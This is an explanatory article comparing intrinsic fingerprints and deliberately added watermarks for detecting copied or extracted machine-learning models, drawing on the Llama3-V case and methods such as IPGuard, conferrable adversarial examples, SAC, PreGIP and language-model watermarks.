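# Intrinsic fingerprints of machine-learning models and how they compare with watermarks

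## Copied models and how a copy can be recognised

An intrinsic fingerprint of a machine-learning model is a feature of its behaviour that identifies it but was not put there for that purpose. A watermark, by contrast, is an identifying signal that the owner deliberately adds. Developers look for intrinsic fingerprints when they suspect that someone else's model is a copy of their own, perhaps changed to hide the copying. The stakes are mostly financial, because training a model can be very expensive, while anyone with access to its weights, which are a file of numbers, can duplicate them. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a reported cost of more than $100 million for training GPT-4.

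In a 2024 dispute over a copied model, the accused conceded within days. On 29 May three researchers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, announced Llama3-V, a model that answers questions about images, and said that $500 was enough to train a model better than OpenAI's GPT-4V. Soon afterwards, in *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, pzc163, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, listed its resemblances to an open model from the MiniCPM team of Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. The two models had the same structure and configuration file, and much of the code differed only in formatting and variable names. Llama3-V even had the special text symbols that the MiniCPM team had newly defined for its own model.

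The MiniCPM team then compared the two models' outputs. It had trained its model to read the Tsinghua bamboo characters, an ancient Chinese script, on scans that it had annotated itself and never published. In its reply to pzc163, the team reported a test on about 1,000 images of these characters. Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5 gave identical answers on 87% of them, and no other pair of models in the test agreed on any. Llama3-V misread 236 images and MiniCPM misread 194, with 182 in common. If the errors had been unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 46. Some images are harder than others, which would raise the overlap for any two models, though hardly to 182. If the set held exactly 1,000 images, both models were right on 752, so about 118 of their 870 identical answers were identical mistakes. Identical mistakes are more telling than errors on the same images, because a character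 can be misread in many ways.

The zero for the other pairs is weaker evidence than it looks. Those models had presumably never learned the script, so their answers would not be expected to match, and the test included no independent model that could read it. But the team also had evidence from the weights. Llama3-V's weights ran in MiniCPM's code after the team renamed the parameters, and a copy of MiniCPM with random noise added to its weights scored almost exactly the same as Llama3-V.

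The two Stanford students admitted that "our architecture is very similar", apologised and took the model down, according to the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*. In their apology, quoted in TechNode's *Stanford AI project authors apologize for plagiarizing Chinese large language model* (2024), they attributed the code to the third member of the team. One of the students said they had asked this colleague for the training code and received no reply, according to Yicai Global's *Stanford AI team says sorry for plagiarizing LLM code*. Training records would settle most such disputes, but an accuser rarely gets them. If the model is a commercial service, the accuser doesn't get the weights either and can examine only the model's answers.

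### How one model descends from another

In a dispute over copying, the victim model is the original, which its owner fears may have been copied, and the suspect model is the one being tested. The suspect is a surrogate if its makers used the victim's weights or trained it on the victim's outputs, and an independent model if they did neither.

Checking whether a model is a copy involves up to three parties. In *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024), an accuser owns the victim model, a responder operates the suspect model, and both trust a verifier. Every developer registers a model before deploying it, by computing a short code that would no longer match if the model changed and getting a secure timestamp for that code. In a dispute, the verifier rejects the claim unless the victim model has the earlier timestamp. This stops a dishonest owner from claiming that an older rival model is a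 copy. The verifier then draws fresh test data, queries both models with it and compares the outputs. Many other proposals have no third party and let the owner do the testing.

The simplest way to obtain a surrogate is to take the weights. In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a large language model called Miqu to Hugging Face, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an internal model leaked by an employee of a business partner. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses this as its standard example of a leak. Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further on new data, pruning sets a share of the weights to zero, quantisation stores them at lower precision, and merging blends them with the weights of another model. All of these have honest uses, and so does building on someone else's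 weights. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) describes an Arabic model that the Saudi company Humain openly derived from the Chinese model MiniMax-M3 and trained on more than a trillion further tokens (units of text). A fingerprint test should flag that model as a descendant of MiniMax-M3 even though it was not stolen.

Model extraction does not require access to the victim's weights. The adversary sends the victim many queries, records the answers, and trains a new model, the surrogate, to reproduce them. The answers may be bare labels, probabilities or richer outputs, and the surrogate may have a completely different architecture. In the attack that Waheed and colleagues use in their tests, training minimises the squared distance between the surrogate's outputs and the victim's on the same inputs. Because the surrogate inherits none of the victim's weights,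 any evidence of copying has to be in its behaviour.

The language-model industry usually calls extraction "distillation", and governments now argue about it. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American firms accuse Chinese rivals of copying their models this way. China's commerce ministry says that many American companies have distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

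If a rival trains a model from scratch on the same data as the victim, a test of dataset ownership should flag it for using the owner's data, but a test of model ownership should clear it because nothing came from the victim model itself. Waheed and colleagues describe a dataset test that relies on the fact that training pushes a classifier's decision boundary, the line at which its answer changes, away from the training examples. A suspect whose boundary lies unusually far from the owner's private examples has probably trained on them. The Llama3-V evidence was partly about data, since the model's ability to read the bamboo script pointed to training on the unpublished scans. The shared mistakes and interchangeable weights were what pointed to copying of the model itself. Intrinsic fingerprints in the sense used here concern model ownership, so the hardest fair test of one is whether it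 clears an independent model trained on the victim's own data. Waheed and colleagues chose this test.

### What the verifier can see

The verifier's access to the suspect model limits what they can compare. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, may return only its top label ("beagle"), a few top labels, or a probability for every category. A language model returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the words. Other services return embeddings. In all these cases the verifier has black-box access, meaning they can query the suspect and see its outputs, but not its weights. The owner has full knowledge of the victim model, so there is usually more information about the victim than about the suspect.

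Weights that are open to inspection can also provide a fingerprint. HuRef, for example, uses a language model's weights to compute a description that stays the same when someone reorders the weights, as Liu and colleagues explain. Such methods suit leaked or relabelled open models but are of little use against extraction or a closed service. The fingerprints of interest here appear in a model's outputs.

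An embedding is the list of numbers with which a model represents an input. Take a model that turns customer reviews into three numbers each (real models use hundreds or thousands):

| Review | Embedding |
|--|--|
| "The parcel came late" | (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) |
| "Delivery took three weeks" | (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) |
| "Lovely colour" | (0.1, 0.9, 0.3) |

The first two lists are about 0.17 apart and the first and third about 1.14 apart, so a program can group the complaints about delivery from these distances alone. Tasks that take embeddings as input, such as grouping, search and classification, are called downstream tasks. No single number in the list means anything by itself. If the model swapped the first and second numbers in every embedding, all the distances would stay the same and the grouping would work as before. Such a swap is a cosmetic transformation, which changes the numbers but hardly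 affects their usefulness. Cosmetic transformations make it harder to compare two models number by number.

Much of the research on fingerprinting embeddings concerns graph neural networks. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, and each node has features. In DBLP, one of the datasets Waheed and colleagues use, the nodes are 17,716 publications, the edges are citations, and each publication has 1,639 features based on its keywords. A graph neural network repeatedly combines a node's features with information from its neighbours. GraphSAGE, a common design, averages the neighbours' information. After two or three rounds, the result is an embedding that reflects both the node's own content and its surroundings. Companies can sell access to these embeddings as a service, which exposes the network to extraction.

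For such networks Nandakumar and Chakrabarti (2026), in *COPYCOP*, give an exact definition of a surrogate. Write h for the victim's embeddings and h′ for the suspect's. The suspect is a surrogate if there is an imitation ĥ and a function φ such that

‖ĥ − h‖ ≤ ε and h′ = φ(ĥ)

for every node of every realistic graph, where ε is a small number. In words, the suspect's outputs are a close imitation of the victim's, possibly passed through a disguise φ. The adversary need not build the imitation and the disguise as separate steps; it is enough that they exist mathematically. Some disguises make no sense (sending every embedding to zero would hide the copy perfectly and leave it worthless), so the definition becomes useful only together with limits on φ. It also leaves out poor imitations. A model trained on the victim's answers that reproduces them badly has a large ε and falls outside the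 definition, though most people would still call it a copy.

### Counting the errors

A fingerprint test normally scores how closely a suspect model resembles a copy and flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold. The true positive rate is the share of surrogates that the test flags, and the false positive rate is the share of independent models that it flags. AUC is the chance that a random surrogate scores higher than a random independent model, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

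Suppose a test gives four surrogates the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Of ten independent models, one scores 0.85 and the rest score below 0.5. With a threshold of 0.5, the test detects all four surrogates and wrongly flags one independent model, so its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 10%. Raising the threshold above 0.85 removes the false positive, but the test then detects only one of the four surrogates. AUC does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the fraction of surrogate–independent pairs in which the surrogate scores higher, which here is 37 of 40, or 0.925.

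A high AUC can be misleading when false accusations do serious harm, so the figure to look for is the true positive rate at a stated, low false positive rate. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, tested a simple baseline that scores a suspect by how probable its text is under the victim model. With one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model as the victim, the baseline reached an AUC of 0.965 but caught only 72% of the surrogates at a false positive rate of 3%. Their own method had a slightly lower AUC, 0.946, but caught 93%.

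### What a fingerprint must do, and in what steps

Lists of requirements differ in wording more than in content. The first is that fingerprinting should not harm the victim model. An intrinsic fingerprint meets it automatically, since the owner changes nothing. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Queries, Representation & Detection*, name four more:

- **Effectiveness:** the test flags an unmodified copy.
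- **Robustness:** it still flags the copy after fine-tuning, pruning or similar changes, and it flags models made by extraction.
- **Uniqueness:** it does not flag independent models.
- **Efficiency:** it needs few queries and little data.

Robustness trades off against uniqueness because a looser threshold catches more heavily altered surrogates but also more independent models that happen to behave alike. Efficiency matters because thousands of odd queries can disrupt a service or alert its operator. Godinot and colleagues compared classifier fingerprints that use between about 100 and 128,000 queries, but most of them stopped improving after 50 to 100 queries.

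The same paper divides every scheme into three steps, and this division also applies well to models other than the image classifiers it was made for. First, the verifier chooses queries, which can be ordinary inputs drawn at random, inputs that the victim gets wrong, groups of variations on a single input, or adversarial inputs (inputs altered slightly to change the victim's answer). Second, the verifier represents the answers in a form that can be compared. The simplest representation is the list of answers itself; others record how similar a model's answers to different queries are to one another. Third, the verifier decides whether the suspect model is a copy, either by measuring the distance between the two models' representations or by giving both to a trained classifier. Either way, the verifier needs a pool of independent models to establish how much resemblance is normal.

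In the Llama3-V case, the queries were the unpublished bamboo characters, the representation was the list of readings, and the decision needed no statistics because the gap between 87% and zero was so wide. Few cases are that easy. Godinot and colleagues tested six schemes with 100 queries each, allowing a false positive rate of 5%. All six detected every unmodified copy of the weights. Of the surrogates trained only on the victim's labels, the best scheme detected 59% and the worst 7%.

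## What is gained and lost by leaving the model unmodified

An owner who finds such detection rates too low can add a watermark before releasing the model. The classic kind for classifiers is a trigger watermark. The owner trains the model to give prearranged, arbitrary answers to a secret set of odd inputs, called triggers, and later checks whether a suspect model gives the same answers. Attackers use the same technique to plant backdoors, which make a model misbehave on inputs the attacker chooses.

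### Planting and checking a trigger watermark

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, worked out the procedure for image classifiers:

1. The owner collects 100 abstract images that belong to none of the model's categories, and gives each one a category at random. One abstract picture became an "automobile".
2. The owner locks the images and labels in cryptographic commitments and publishes these with a time stamp. A commitment works like a sealed envelope: nobody else can read the contents and the owner can't change them.
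3. The owner trains the model on its normal data, adding two trigger images to every batch. A large network has enough spare capacity to memorise the arbitrary labels alongside its real task.
4. In a dispute, the owner opens the commitments, and the verifier sends the images to the suspect and counts the answers that match.

Marked models matched all 100 labels. Unmarked models did about as well as guessing, matching 7% on CIFAR-10, an image collection with ten categories, and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

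The owner can also add the triggers to a finished model by training it further, but the mark is then easier to remove. When Adi and colleagues gave a CIFAR-100 model a new output layer and retrained the whole network, a mark added late largely disappeared, while one present from the start of training survived. Opening the commitments also reveals the triggers, and anyone who learns them can remove them with further training. The owner can plant several sets of triggers and reveal one per dispute, but only as many as the model can hold without losing accuracy.

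### The case for leaving the model alone

The argument for fingerprints has three premises: embedding a watermark reduces a model's accuracy, it is too late to watermark models already released, and a copy made by extraction may lack the watermark.

Cao, Jia and Gong (2021), who introduced *IPGuard*, a fingerprint that uses inputs near a classifier's decision boundary, argued that even a 1% loss of accuracy is intolerable in healthcare and finance. They cited the 2019 paper on DeepSigns, a watermarking method, in which embedding just 20 watermark inputs in a model for ImageNet, a large image collection, lowered its accuracy by about 0.5 points. For comparison, they noted that a redesign of a leading ImageNet network had raised accuracy by only 1 point.

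That figure is now mainly of historical interest, and other measurements from the same period were lower. Adding 100 triggers reduced the accuracy of Adi and colleagues' CIFAR-100 model by 0.34 points, while their marked CIFAR-10 model was 0.39 points more accurate than the unmarked one, presumably because of noise. A fingerprint therefore has no effect on accuracy, whereas a watermark usually reduces it only slightly, by an amount the owner has to measure for each new model.

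Cao and colleagues object that nobody can watermark an old classifier that is too hard to retrain. Adding a watermark after the original training partly answers this objection, since it takes only some further training. But this cannot mark the copies of a released model that other people already hold, so if an unmarked model has leaked, only a fingerprint can identify its descendants. The MiniCPM team, for instance, could test Llama3-V without having prepared for a dispute.

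The premise about extraction depends on which inputs the adversary sends, and these are normally ordinary. If no query resembles a trigger, the surrogate has no training data from which to learn the planted answers. A fingerprint relies instead on the model's ordinary behaviour, which extraction aims to copy. Fingerprints therefore have a better chance of surviving extraction, but they can still fail. The detection rates of 7% to 59% for surrogates trained on labels came from fingerprints, and Cao and colleagues did not test IPGuard against extraction, citing limited resources.

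### A graph watermark before and after extraction

PreGIP is a watermark for graph neural networks that output embeddings, and researchers have tested it both on reused weights and after extraction. Dai, Lin and Wang (2024), in *PreGIP*, started from the problem that the owner of such a network doesn't know which categories its users will care about, and so has no labels to assign to triggers. They generate 20 pairs of artificial graphs with random features and random edges. The two graphs in a pair differ in size and density, so an ordinary network should give them different embeddings. The owner trains the network to give them nearly the same one, by adding this penalty for each pair:

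‖h_a − h_b‖² + Σ max(0, m − ‖h_k − h_i‖²)

Here h_a and h_b are the embeddings of the paired graphs, h_k is either of them, h_i is the embedding of a real graph, and m is a minimum squared distance. The first term moves the pair's embeddings closer together. The sum runs over both graphs in the pair and a sample of real graphs, and it keeps the artificial graphs' embeddings away from the real ones so that forcing the pair together does little harm in normal use. A classifier built on these embeddings will then tend to put both graphs of a pair in the same category, and the test score is the share of pairs it classifies this way.

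Dai and colleagues also designed their watermark to withstand fine-tuning. During training, they repeatedly searched for the small change in the weights that would damage the watermark most, and adjusted the network so that the watermark survived it. When a copier reused the network unchanged, the test reached an AUC of 1.00 on all three main datasets, and accuracy on the downstream task was 0.2 to 0.3 points lower than an unmarked network's. After fine-tuning, the AUC was between 0.90 and 0.99.

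In all these tests the copier had the network's weights. In 2026 Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tried extraction instead, on 14 datasets and five network architectures. They marked each victim with PreGIP, trained surrogates to reproduce its embeddings of ordinary graphs, and measured how well the watermark separated surrogates from independent models. The average AUC by architecture ranged from 0.65 to 0.85:

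| Victim's architecture | PreGIP's average AUC after extraction |
|--|--|
| GCN | 0.85 |
| MixHop | 0.81 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.77 |
| ARMA | 0.76 |
| GIN | 0.65 |

Nandakumar and Chakrabarti, who proposed a rival method, had to devise a score for PreGIP because the original score needs a classifier's predictions and their suspect models returned embeddings. They divided the average distance between the embeddings of paired graphs by the average distance for random pairs. The choice of score matters a great deal. With cosine similarity, which compares the directions of embeddings, the averages fell to between 0.25 and 0.76.

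Some individual results are also odd. For GIN networks on three datasets, the AUC was 0, meaning that every surrogate looked less like a copy than every independent model did. If the watermark had simply vanished, the AUCs should be scattered around 0.5. Perhaps the score also picks up differences in how networks spread out random graphs. The test is good evidence that PreGIP becomes unreliable after extraction, but the exact averages are less reliable.

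### A false positive rate that the owner can calculate

The best argument for watermarks is that the owner chooses the signal, and can choose it at random. Suppose an owner plants 20 triggers, each with a random label from 10 categories. The developers of an independent model know nothing about these labels, so whatever their model answers to a trigger, the chance of a match is 1 in 10. This is true even of a model that answers "cat" every time. The expected number of matches is 2, and the probability of exactly k matches is

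C(20, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k triggers out of 20. For k = 15 this comes to 15,504 × 10⁻¹⁵ × 0.590, or 9.15 × 10⁻¹². Adding the probabilities for 16 to 20 matches gives 9.48 × 10⁻¹². An owner who requires at least 15 matches will therefore accuse an independent model about 9 times in a trillion, and a surrogate can lose a quarter of its triggers to fine-tuning and still fail to escape.

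The calculation assumes that the owner fixed the labels before seeing the suspect's answers, so the owner needs the time-stamped commitments to show this. It does not require knowing how independent models behave.

Two independent models often agree because they learned the same task from similar data, and there is no formula for how much agreement to expect. The owner therefore can't calculate a fingerprint's false-alarm rate and can only estimate it from the pool of independent models. Godinot and colleagues warn that fingerprinting, unlike watermarking, comes with no theoretical guarantee on false alarms.

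If such a pool contains 100 independent models and all of them score below the threshold, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. This bound holds only if the suspect resembles the models in the pool. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti suggest training several independent networks on the victim's own data and using those to set the threshold. This is feasible for small graph networks, but hardly for a language model that cost $100 million to train.

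Some watermarks also need calibration. PreGIP tests whether a classifier puts both graphs of a pair in the same category, and it uses no random labels. If a downstream task has only two categories, an independent classifier might easily put both graphs in the same category half the time or more. An owner who uses PreGIP therefore modifies the model and still has to measure how independent models score.

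### Newer watermarks for language models

Trigger watermarks for language models have drawn further objections. Fine-tuning can erase the memorised answers, a new system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model) can change them, and a deployer can filter out strange questions. Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) confirmed these objections in *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*. They adapted an earlier scheme with 1,024 planted question–answer pairs to three chat models, and it survived only 1 of 18 fine-tuning runs. A scheme with eight strings of gibberish as questions did somewhat better, but another language model easily flagged them as suspicious.

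Two newer methods try to meet these objections. Both were introduced as fingerprints, but the owner adds the signal by training the model, so they are watermarks in the sense used here.

*Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, introduced the first of them. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short answers, such as "Sure" and "Without a doubt". A hash function, which turns any text into a fixed but unpredictable number, then assigns an answer to each question. Its input includes all ten questions and the whole answer list, so changing one question reassigns all the answers. The owner fine-tunes the model to give the assigned answers under many system prompts and with random text around the questions. An extra term in the training objective keeps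 the model's other answers close to those of the original model.

A suspect counts as a copy if at least two of its ten answers begin as assigned. In measurements, unmarked models gave an assigned answer less than once in 1,000 times. At that rate, the calculated chance of two or more matches is about 4.5 in 100,000. If the owner relied only on the hash, which gives each answer about a 1-in-256 chance of matching, the chance of two or more matches would be about 7 in 10,000. That is low for an honest test, but a dishonest claimant could get two matches by chance after rewording a question about 1,500 times, so the questions still need a time stamp.

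Most of the marked models' benchmark scores stayed within 2% of the original's. The largest drop was 6.2%, for one of the four models on a mathematics test. Under hostile system prompts, such as an order to talk like a pirate, the models still gave the assigned answers to questions made of random tokens more than 99% of the time. When another model paraphrased every output, only two of the ten answers survived, the minimum needed to identify the model.

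Fine-tuning made the watermark harder to detect. For one chat model fine-tuned on medical conversations, the owner might need up to 25 rounds of questions to be 99% sure of two matches. More rounds also give an independent model more chances to match by accident. At an assumed false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per round, 25 rounds would raise the overall rate to about 2.4%, although the measured rate for that model was far lower.

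Gloaguen and colleagues dropped fixed questions altogether. Their signal appears whenever the model answers in a chosen domain, which in their main experiments was French. It is a statistical bias in the choice of words. At each step, a secret key and the preceding token split the vocabulary into a "green" quarter and a "red" remainder, and the owner trains the model to favour green tokens in French while leaving its other output alone. To test a suspect, the owner sends it 1,000 French prompts and counts the green tokens in the replies. An unmarked model should use about 25%. The statistic is

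Z = (g − 0.25) / √(0.25 × 0.75 / n)

where g is the green share and n the number of tokens counted (the full version includes a correction to the variance). At their false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, Z must exceed about 3.1. With 100,000 tokens, a green share of 25.5% is enough. A copier who merely weakens the bias therefore gains little, because the owner can collect more text.

The test detected the watermark in all 25 deployment scenarios Gloaguen and colleagues tried, including fine-tuning, quantisation, pruning half the weights and translating the replies into Chinese and back. It also succeeded in five scenarios aimed at this watermark, such as fine-tuning on French conversations and instructing the model to reply only in English. Average benchmark scores barely changed, but scores on a French benchmark fell by 1 to 3 points, and the smallest model lost 6 points on a programming test.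 The French prompts look ordinary, and a language model judge flagged none of them. A deployer who learned the domain could refuse all French prompts, but this would drive away French-speaking customers.

These results resolve much of the concern about accuracy and most of the concern about fine-tuning, but they don't help with models already released. The tests in both papers also start from the marked model's own weights, so they don't show whether a watermark survives extraction, in which an adversary trains a surrogate on the model's replies. Chain & Hash would probably not survive, because an adversary is unlikely to ask its ten secret questions. The French watermark is more likely to survive, since a surrogate trained on many of the model's French replies might learn the same bias.

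| | Intrinsic fingerprint | Watermark |
|--|--|--|
| Effect on the model | None | Usually small, but the owner has to measure it |
| Copies of models already released | The owner can test them | The owner can test them only if the mark came first |
| False positive rate | The owner estimates it from independent models | The owner can calculate it if the signal is random |
| Extraction | Surrogates inherit some ordinary behaviour, but detection rates vary widely | Surrogates may never learn the signal |
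| Leaked test queries | The owner can often draw new ones | A copier can train the triggers away or block the domain |

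## Comparing the labels that classifiers give

The simplest fingerprint of a classifier is the list of labels it gives to a set of inputs. The verifier sends the same inputs to the suspect model and counts the matching labels. Two good classifiers agree on most ordinary inputs, so a high count on such inputs is weak evidence of copying. Cao and colleagues trained 50 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, and each had a test accuracy of 91% or 92%. Since each errs on no more than 9% of the test images, any two must agree on at least 82% of them, and a match of 85% would be no evidence of copying.

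The lowest detection rate in Godinot and colleagues' comparison, 7%, came from randomly chosen images. An input is useful if surrogates give it the same label as the victim and independent models give it a different one. Most research on classifier fingerprints is about finding such inputs.

### Points near the decision boundary

IPGuard, which Cao and colleagues first circulated in 2019, fingerprints a classifier using inputs near its decision boundary. A classifier computes a score for each category, called a logit, and outputs the category with the highest logit. On the boundary, two categories tie for the highest logit. Models trained from different starting weights have different boundaries, even with the same design and data, whereas a copy of the weights has the same boundary as the original.

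Random sampling would almost never hit the boundary, so IPGuard searches for it. The search starts from a training image that the victim labels i, picks another label j, and changes the pixels step by step to reduce

ReLU(Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + ReLU(max Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x))

The Z values are the victim's logits for image x, the maximum is over all categories t other than i and j, and ReLU(s) is s when s is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum is zero when j's logit exceeds i's by at least k and no other category's logit exceeds i's. Suppose i is "cat", j is "truck" and k is 1, and the image starts with logits of 8 for "cat", 3 for "truck" and 2 for the next category. The sum is then 8 − 3 + 1 = 6. When the pixel changes have lowered the "cat" logit to 5 and raised the "truck" logit to 6, the sum is zero and the search stops. The victim now labels the image "truck", by a margin of 1.

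The margin k controls the trade-off between robustness and uniqueness. With k = 0 the two labels tie, and even a tiny change to the weights can change the label, so a lightly modified copy may fail to match. With a very large k the image lies deep inside the "truck" region, where many independent models would also label it "truck".

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021) measured how severe this second problem can be in *High-Robustness, Low-Transferability Fingerprinting of Neural Networks*. They started from random noise and generated images to which a network called VGG-16 gave a chosen label with near certainty. A related network, VGG-19, chose the same label out of ImageNet's 1,000 for 47% of the images. The researchers then tried to make the images more robust by adding random noise to VGG-16's weights during the search. Agreement with VGG-19 rose to 60% at the lowest noise level and 95%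 at the highest. When they also filtered out the coarse patterns in the images, which different networks tend to respond to in the same way, agreement at the lowest noise level fell to 24%.

To use IPGuard, the owner makes 100 points and records the victim's labels for them. A suspect counts as a copy if the share of matching labels reaches a threshold. In Cao and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, no independent model matched on more than 9% of the points, while every copy, including the fine-tuned and pruned ones, matched on at least 71%. On ImageNet, independent models matched on at most 1% and copies on at least 90%. The independent models did no better than guessing, presumably because most of these models still gave the altered images their original labels.

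An older attack by Carlini and Wagner finds points that separate the models equally well, but it takes about 20 minutes per point on an ImageNet classifier because it looks for the smallest change that alters the label. IPGuard does not require the change to be small and takes about 76 seconds per point, so it finds 100 points in roughly 2 hours instead of 34. A cruder attack that changes the image in a single step produced all 100 points in 12 seconds, but they were much less distinctive. On CIFAR-10, one independent model matched the original model's labels on 78% of the points from this attack, more than some of the copies did.

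### Adversarial examples that carry over only to surrogates

All of Cao and colleagues' copies started from the victim's weights. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*, tested IPGuard on surrogates trained from scratch on the victim's labels. On average, these surrogates matched the victim on 17.6% of the points and independent models matched it on 16.3%, so the fingerprint hardly distinguished the two groups (AUC 0.63). Peng, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks Globally via Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, suggest that this happens because each point captures the boundary only in its own small neighbourhood, and extraction can shift the boundary there.

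Lukas and colleagues' alternative is to choose adversarial examples by trying them out on other models. Some adversarial examples made for one model also mislead others. The useful ones, which they call conferrable, mislead the victim's surrogates but not independent models. For an input x and a wrong label t, the score is

Confer(x, t) = S × (1 − R)

where S is the share of surrogates that answer t and R is the share of independent models that do. If 17 of 18 surrogates and 2 of 18 independent models answer t, the score is 0.94 × 0.89 = 0.84.

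The owner first has to build the models on which to measure this score:

1. The owner trains 18 surrogates on data labelled by the victim, and 18 independent models on the same data with the true labels.
2. The owner combines all 36 into one large model whose output approximates the score, so that a gradient search can increase it.
3. The search alters an image, within a limit ε on the size of the change, until the victim gives a new label, the surrogates follow and the independent models do not.
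4. The owner keeps only images with a score of at least 0.95. With 18 models of each kind, this means that every surrogate must give the new label and no independent model may.

With 100 such images, the AUC on newly trained surrogates and independent models was 1.0. But the test used only about ten models of each kind, and the two groups were closer than the score suggests. Independent models gave the expected wrong label more than half the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. Lukas and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities between categories. A model that misclassifies an altered image of a cat will probably label it a dog, whoever trained the model. Models trained on the same data also tend to have the same weaknesses.

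The limit ε has much the same effect as IPGuard's margin. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.15 increased the share of images on which surrogates matched from 85% to 98%, and the share for independent models from 42% to 75%. At ε = 0.01, the average score was nearly perfect on the 36 models used in the search but only 0.49 on new models. So the images are partly tailored to those 36, and a larger pool would probably help.

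An adversary can also defeat this fingerprint with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with corrected labels to the training data and makes a model less sensitive to such alterations. Surrogates trained this way matched on only 15% of the images at ε = 0.025, far below the rate for independent models, so the test would classify them as independent.

Later measurements found a smaller gap between the two methods. Guan, Liang and He (2022), in *Are You Stealing My Model?*, tested both on surrogates trained on a CIFAR-10 victim's labels and found AUCs of 0.81 for IPGuard and 0.83 for conferrable examples. On a set of 100 categories from Tiny-ImageNet, the AUCs were 0.97 and 1.00. Adversarial training brought both AUCs close to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Preparing the conferrable examples took seven hours, compared with less than eight minutes for IPGuard.

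Peng and colleagues instead look for a single alteration that changes the label the victim model gives to almost any image. The verifier sends both models ordinary images with and without this alteration, and a trained network compares how their outputs change. They trained this network to distinguish surrogates from independent models trained on the victim's data.

### Shared mistakes

Godinot and colleagues proposed a much simpler test that needs no adversarial examples. The owner takes labelled images that the victim gets wrong and checks whether the suspect gives the same wrong labels. The test is called the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's line that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Similarly, an image has one correct label but many possible wrong ones. The MiniCPM team relied on the same idea when it compared misread bamboo characters.

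An exact copy always gives the same wrong label, so the test never misses one. For any other model, the chance that a single query clears it is at least

(δ − (1 − α′)) / (1 − α)

where α is the victim's accuracy, α′ is the suspect's, and δ is the share of inputs on which they disagree.

An example with 1,000 images shows where the formula comes from. Suppose both models are 90% accurate and they disagree on 150 images. When they disagree and the victim is right, the suspect must be wrong, which can happen on at most 100 images. So at least 50 of the disagreements fall among the victim's 100 mistakes. A query drawn from those mistakes therefore clears the suspect with probability at least 0.5, compared with 0.15 for a query drawn at random from all 1,000 images.

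The true figure in this example is even higher. The two models are equally accurate, so the victim is wrong where the suspect is right exactly as often as the reverse. At least half of the 150 disagreements must then fall on inputs the victim gets wrong. That is at least 75 of the victim's 100 mistakes, which raises the lower bound to 0.75. If the verifier sends all 100 of these inputs, an exact copy matches the victim on every one, and this independent model matches on at most 25.

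The owner cannot calculate a false positive rate from the formula, because the formula depends on how often the two models disagree. Blurred or mislabelled images may also lead independent models to the same mistake. The formula also doesn't cover altered copies or surrogates made by extraction. Surrogates should repeat many of the victim's mistakes, since they are trained on the victim's answers, including the wrong ones, but how many they repeat has to be measured by experiment. The test also needs enough mistakes. Collecting 100 takes about 1,000 labelled images if the victim is 90% accurate, and about 10,000 if it is 99% accurate.

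### Comparing pairs of answers

Guan and colleagues' own method, SAC (short for "sample correlation"), compares the relationships among a model's answers. If the victim gives two images similar outputs, a surrogate probably will too, even if its individual answers have shifted. The verifier computes the similarity of the outputs for every pair of n images and arranges the results in a table, C for the victim and C′ for the suspect. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for outputs that point in the same direction and 0 for outputs with nothing in common. The distance between the models is

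(1/n²) × Σ |Cᵢⱼ − C′ᵢⱼ|

summed over all entries, and a suspect counts as a copy if this distance is below a threshold.

Take three images and a victim that returns these probabilities:

| Image | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|--|--|--|--|
| A | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The victim's similarity is 0.94 for A and B, 0.03 for A and C, and 0.06 for B and C. If a suspect's similarity is 0.30 for A and B and matches the victim's for the other pairs, the distance is 2 × 0.64 / 9 = 0.14, because each pair appears twice in the table. A suspect that returned the victim's probabilities with the columns in a different order would have a distance of zero, although comparing labels by position would find few or no matches.

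SAC also works when the suspect returns only its top label. The verifier turns each label into a probability list that gives the chosen category most of the weight and spreads the rest evenly. Any two images with the same label then have a similarity of 1, and all pairs with different labels share the same lower value, so the table records only which images the model gives the same label. On CIFAR-10, SAC still achieved an AUC of 1.0 on extracted surrogates with this reduced information.

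Ordinary images are poor queries here too, because good classifiers group them in the same way. One version of SAC uses images that the victim and several surrogates trained by the owner all misclassify. A faster version cuts a patch from one image, pastes it into another and flips the result, which takes 4.45 seconds and requires no extra models. For surrogates trained on labels, the AUC was 0.88 with 100 ordinary images and 1.00 with the patched images. Adversarial training of the surrogates reduced these figures to 0.78 and 0.92, a much smaller loss than for the methods based on adversarial examples.

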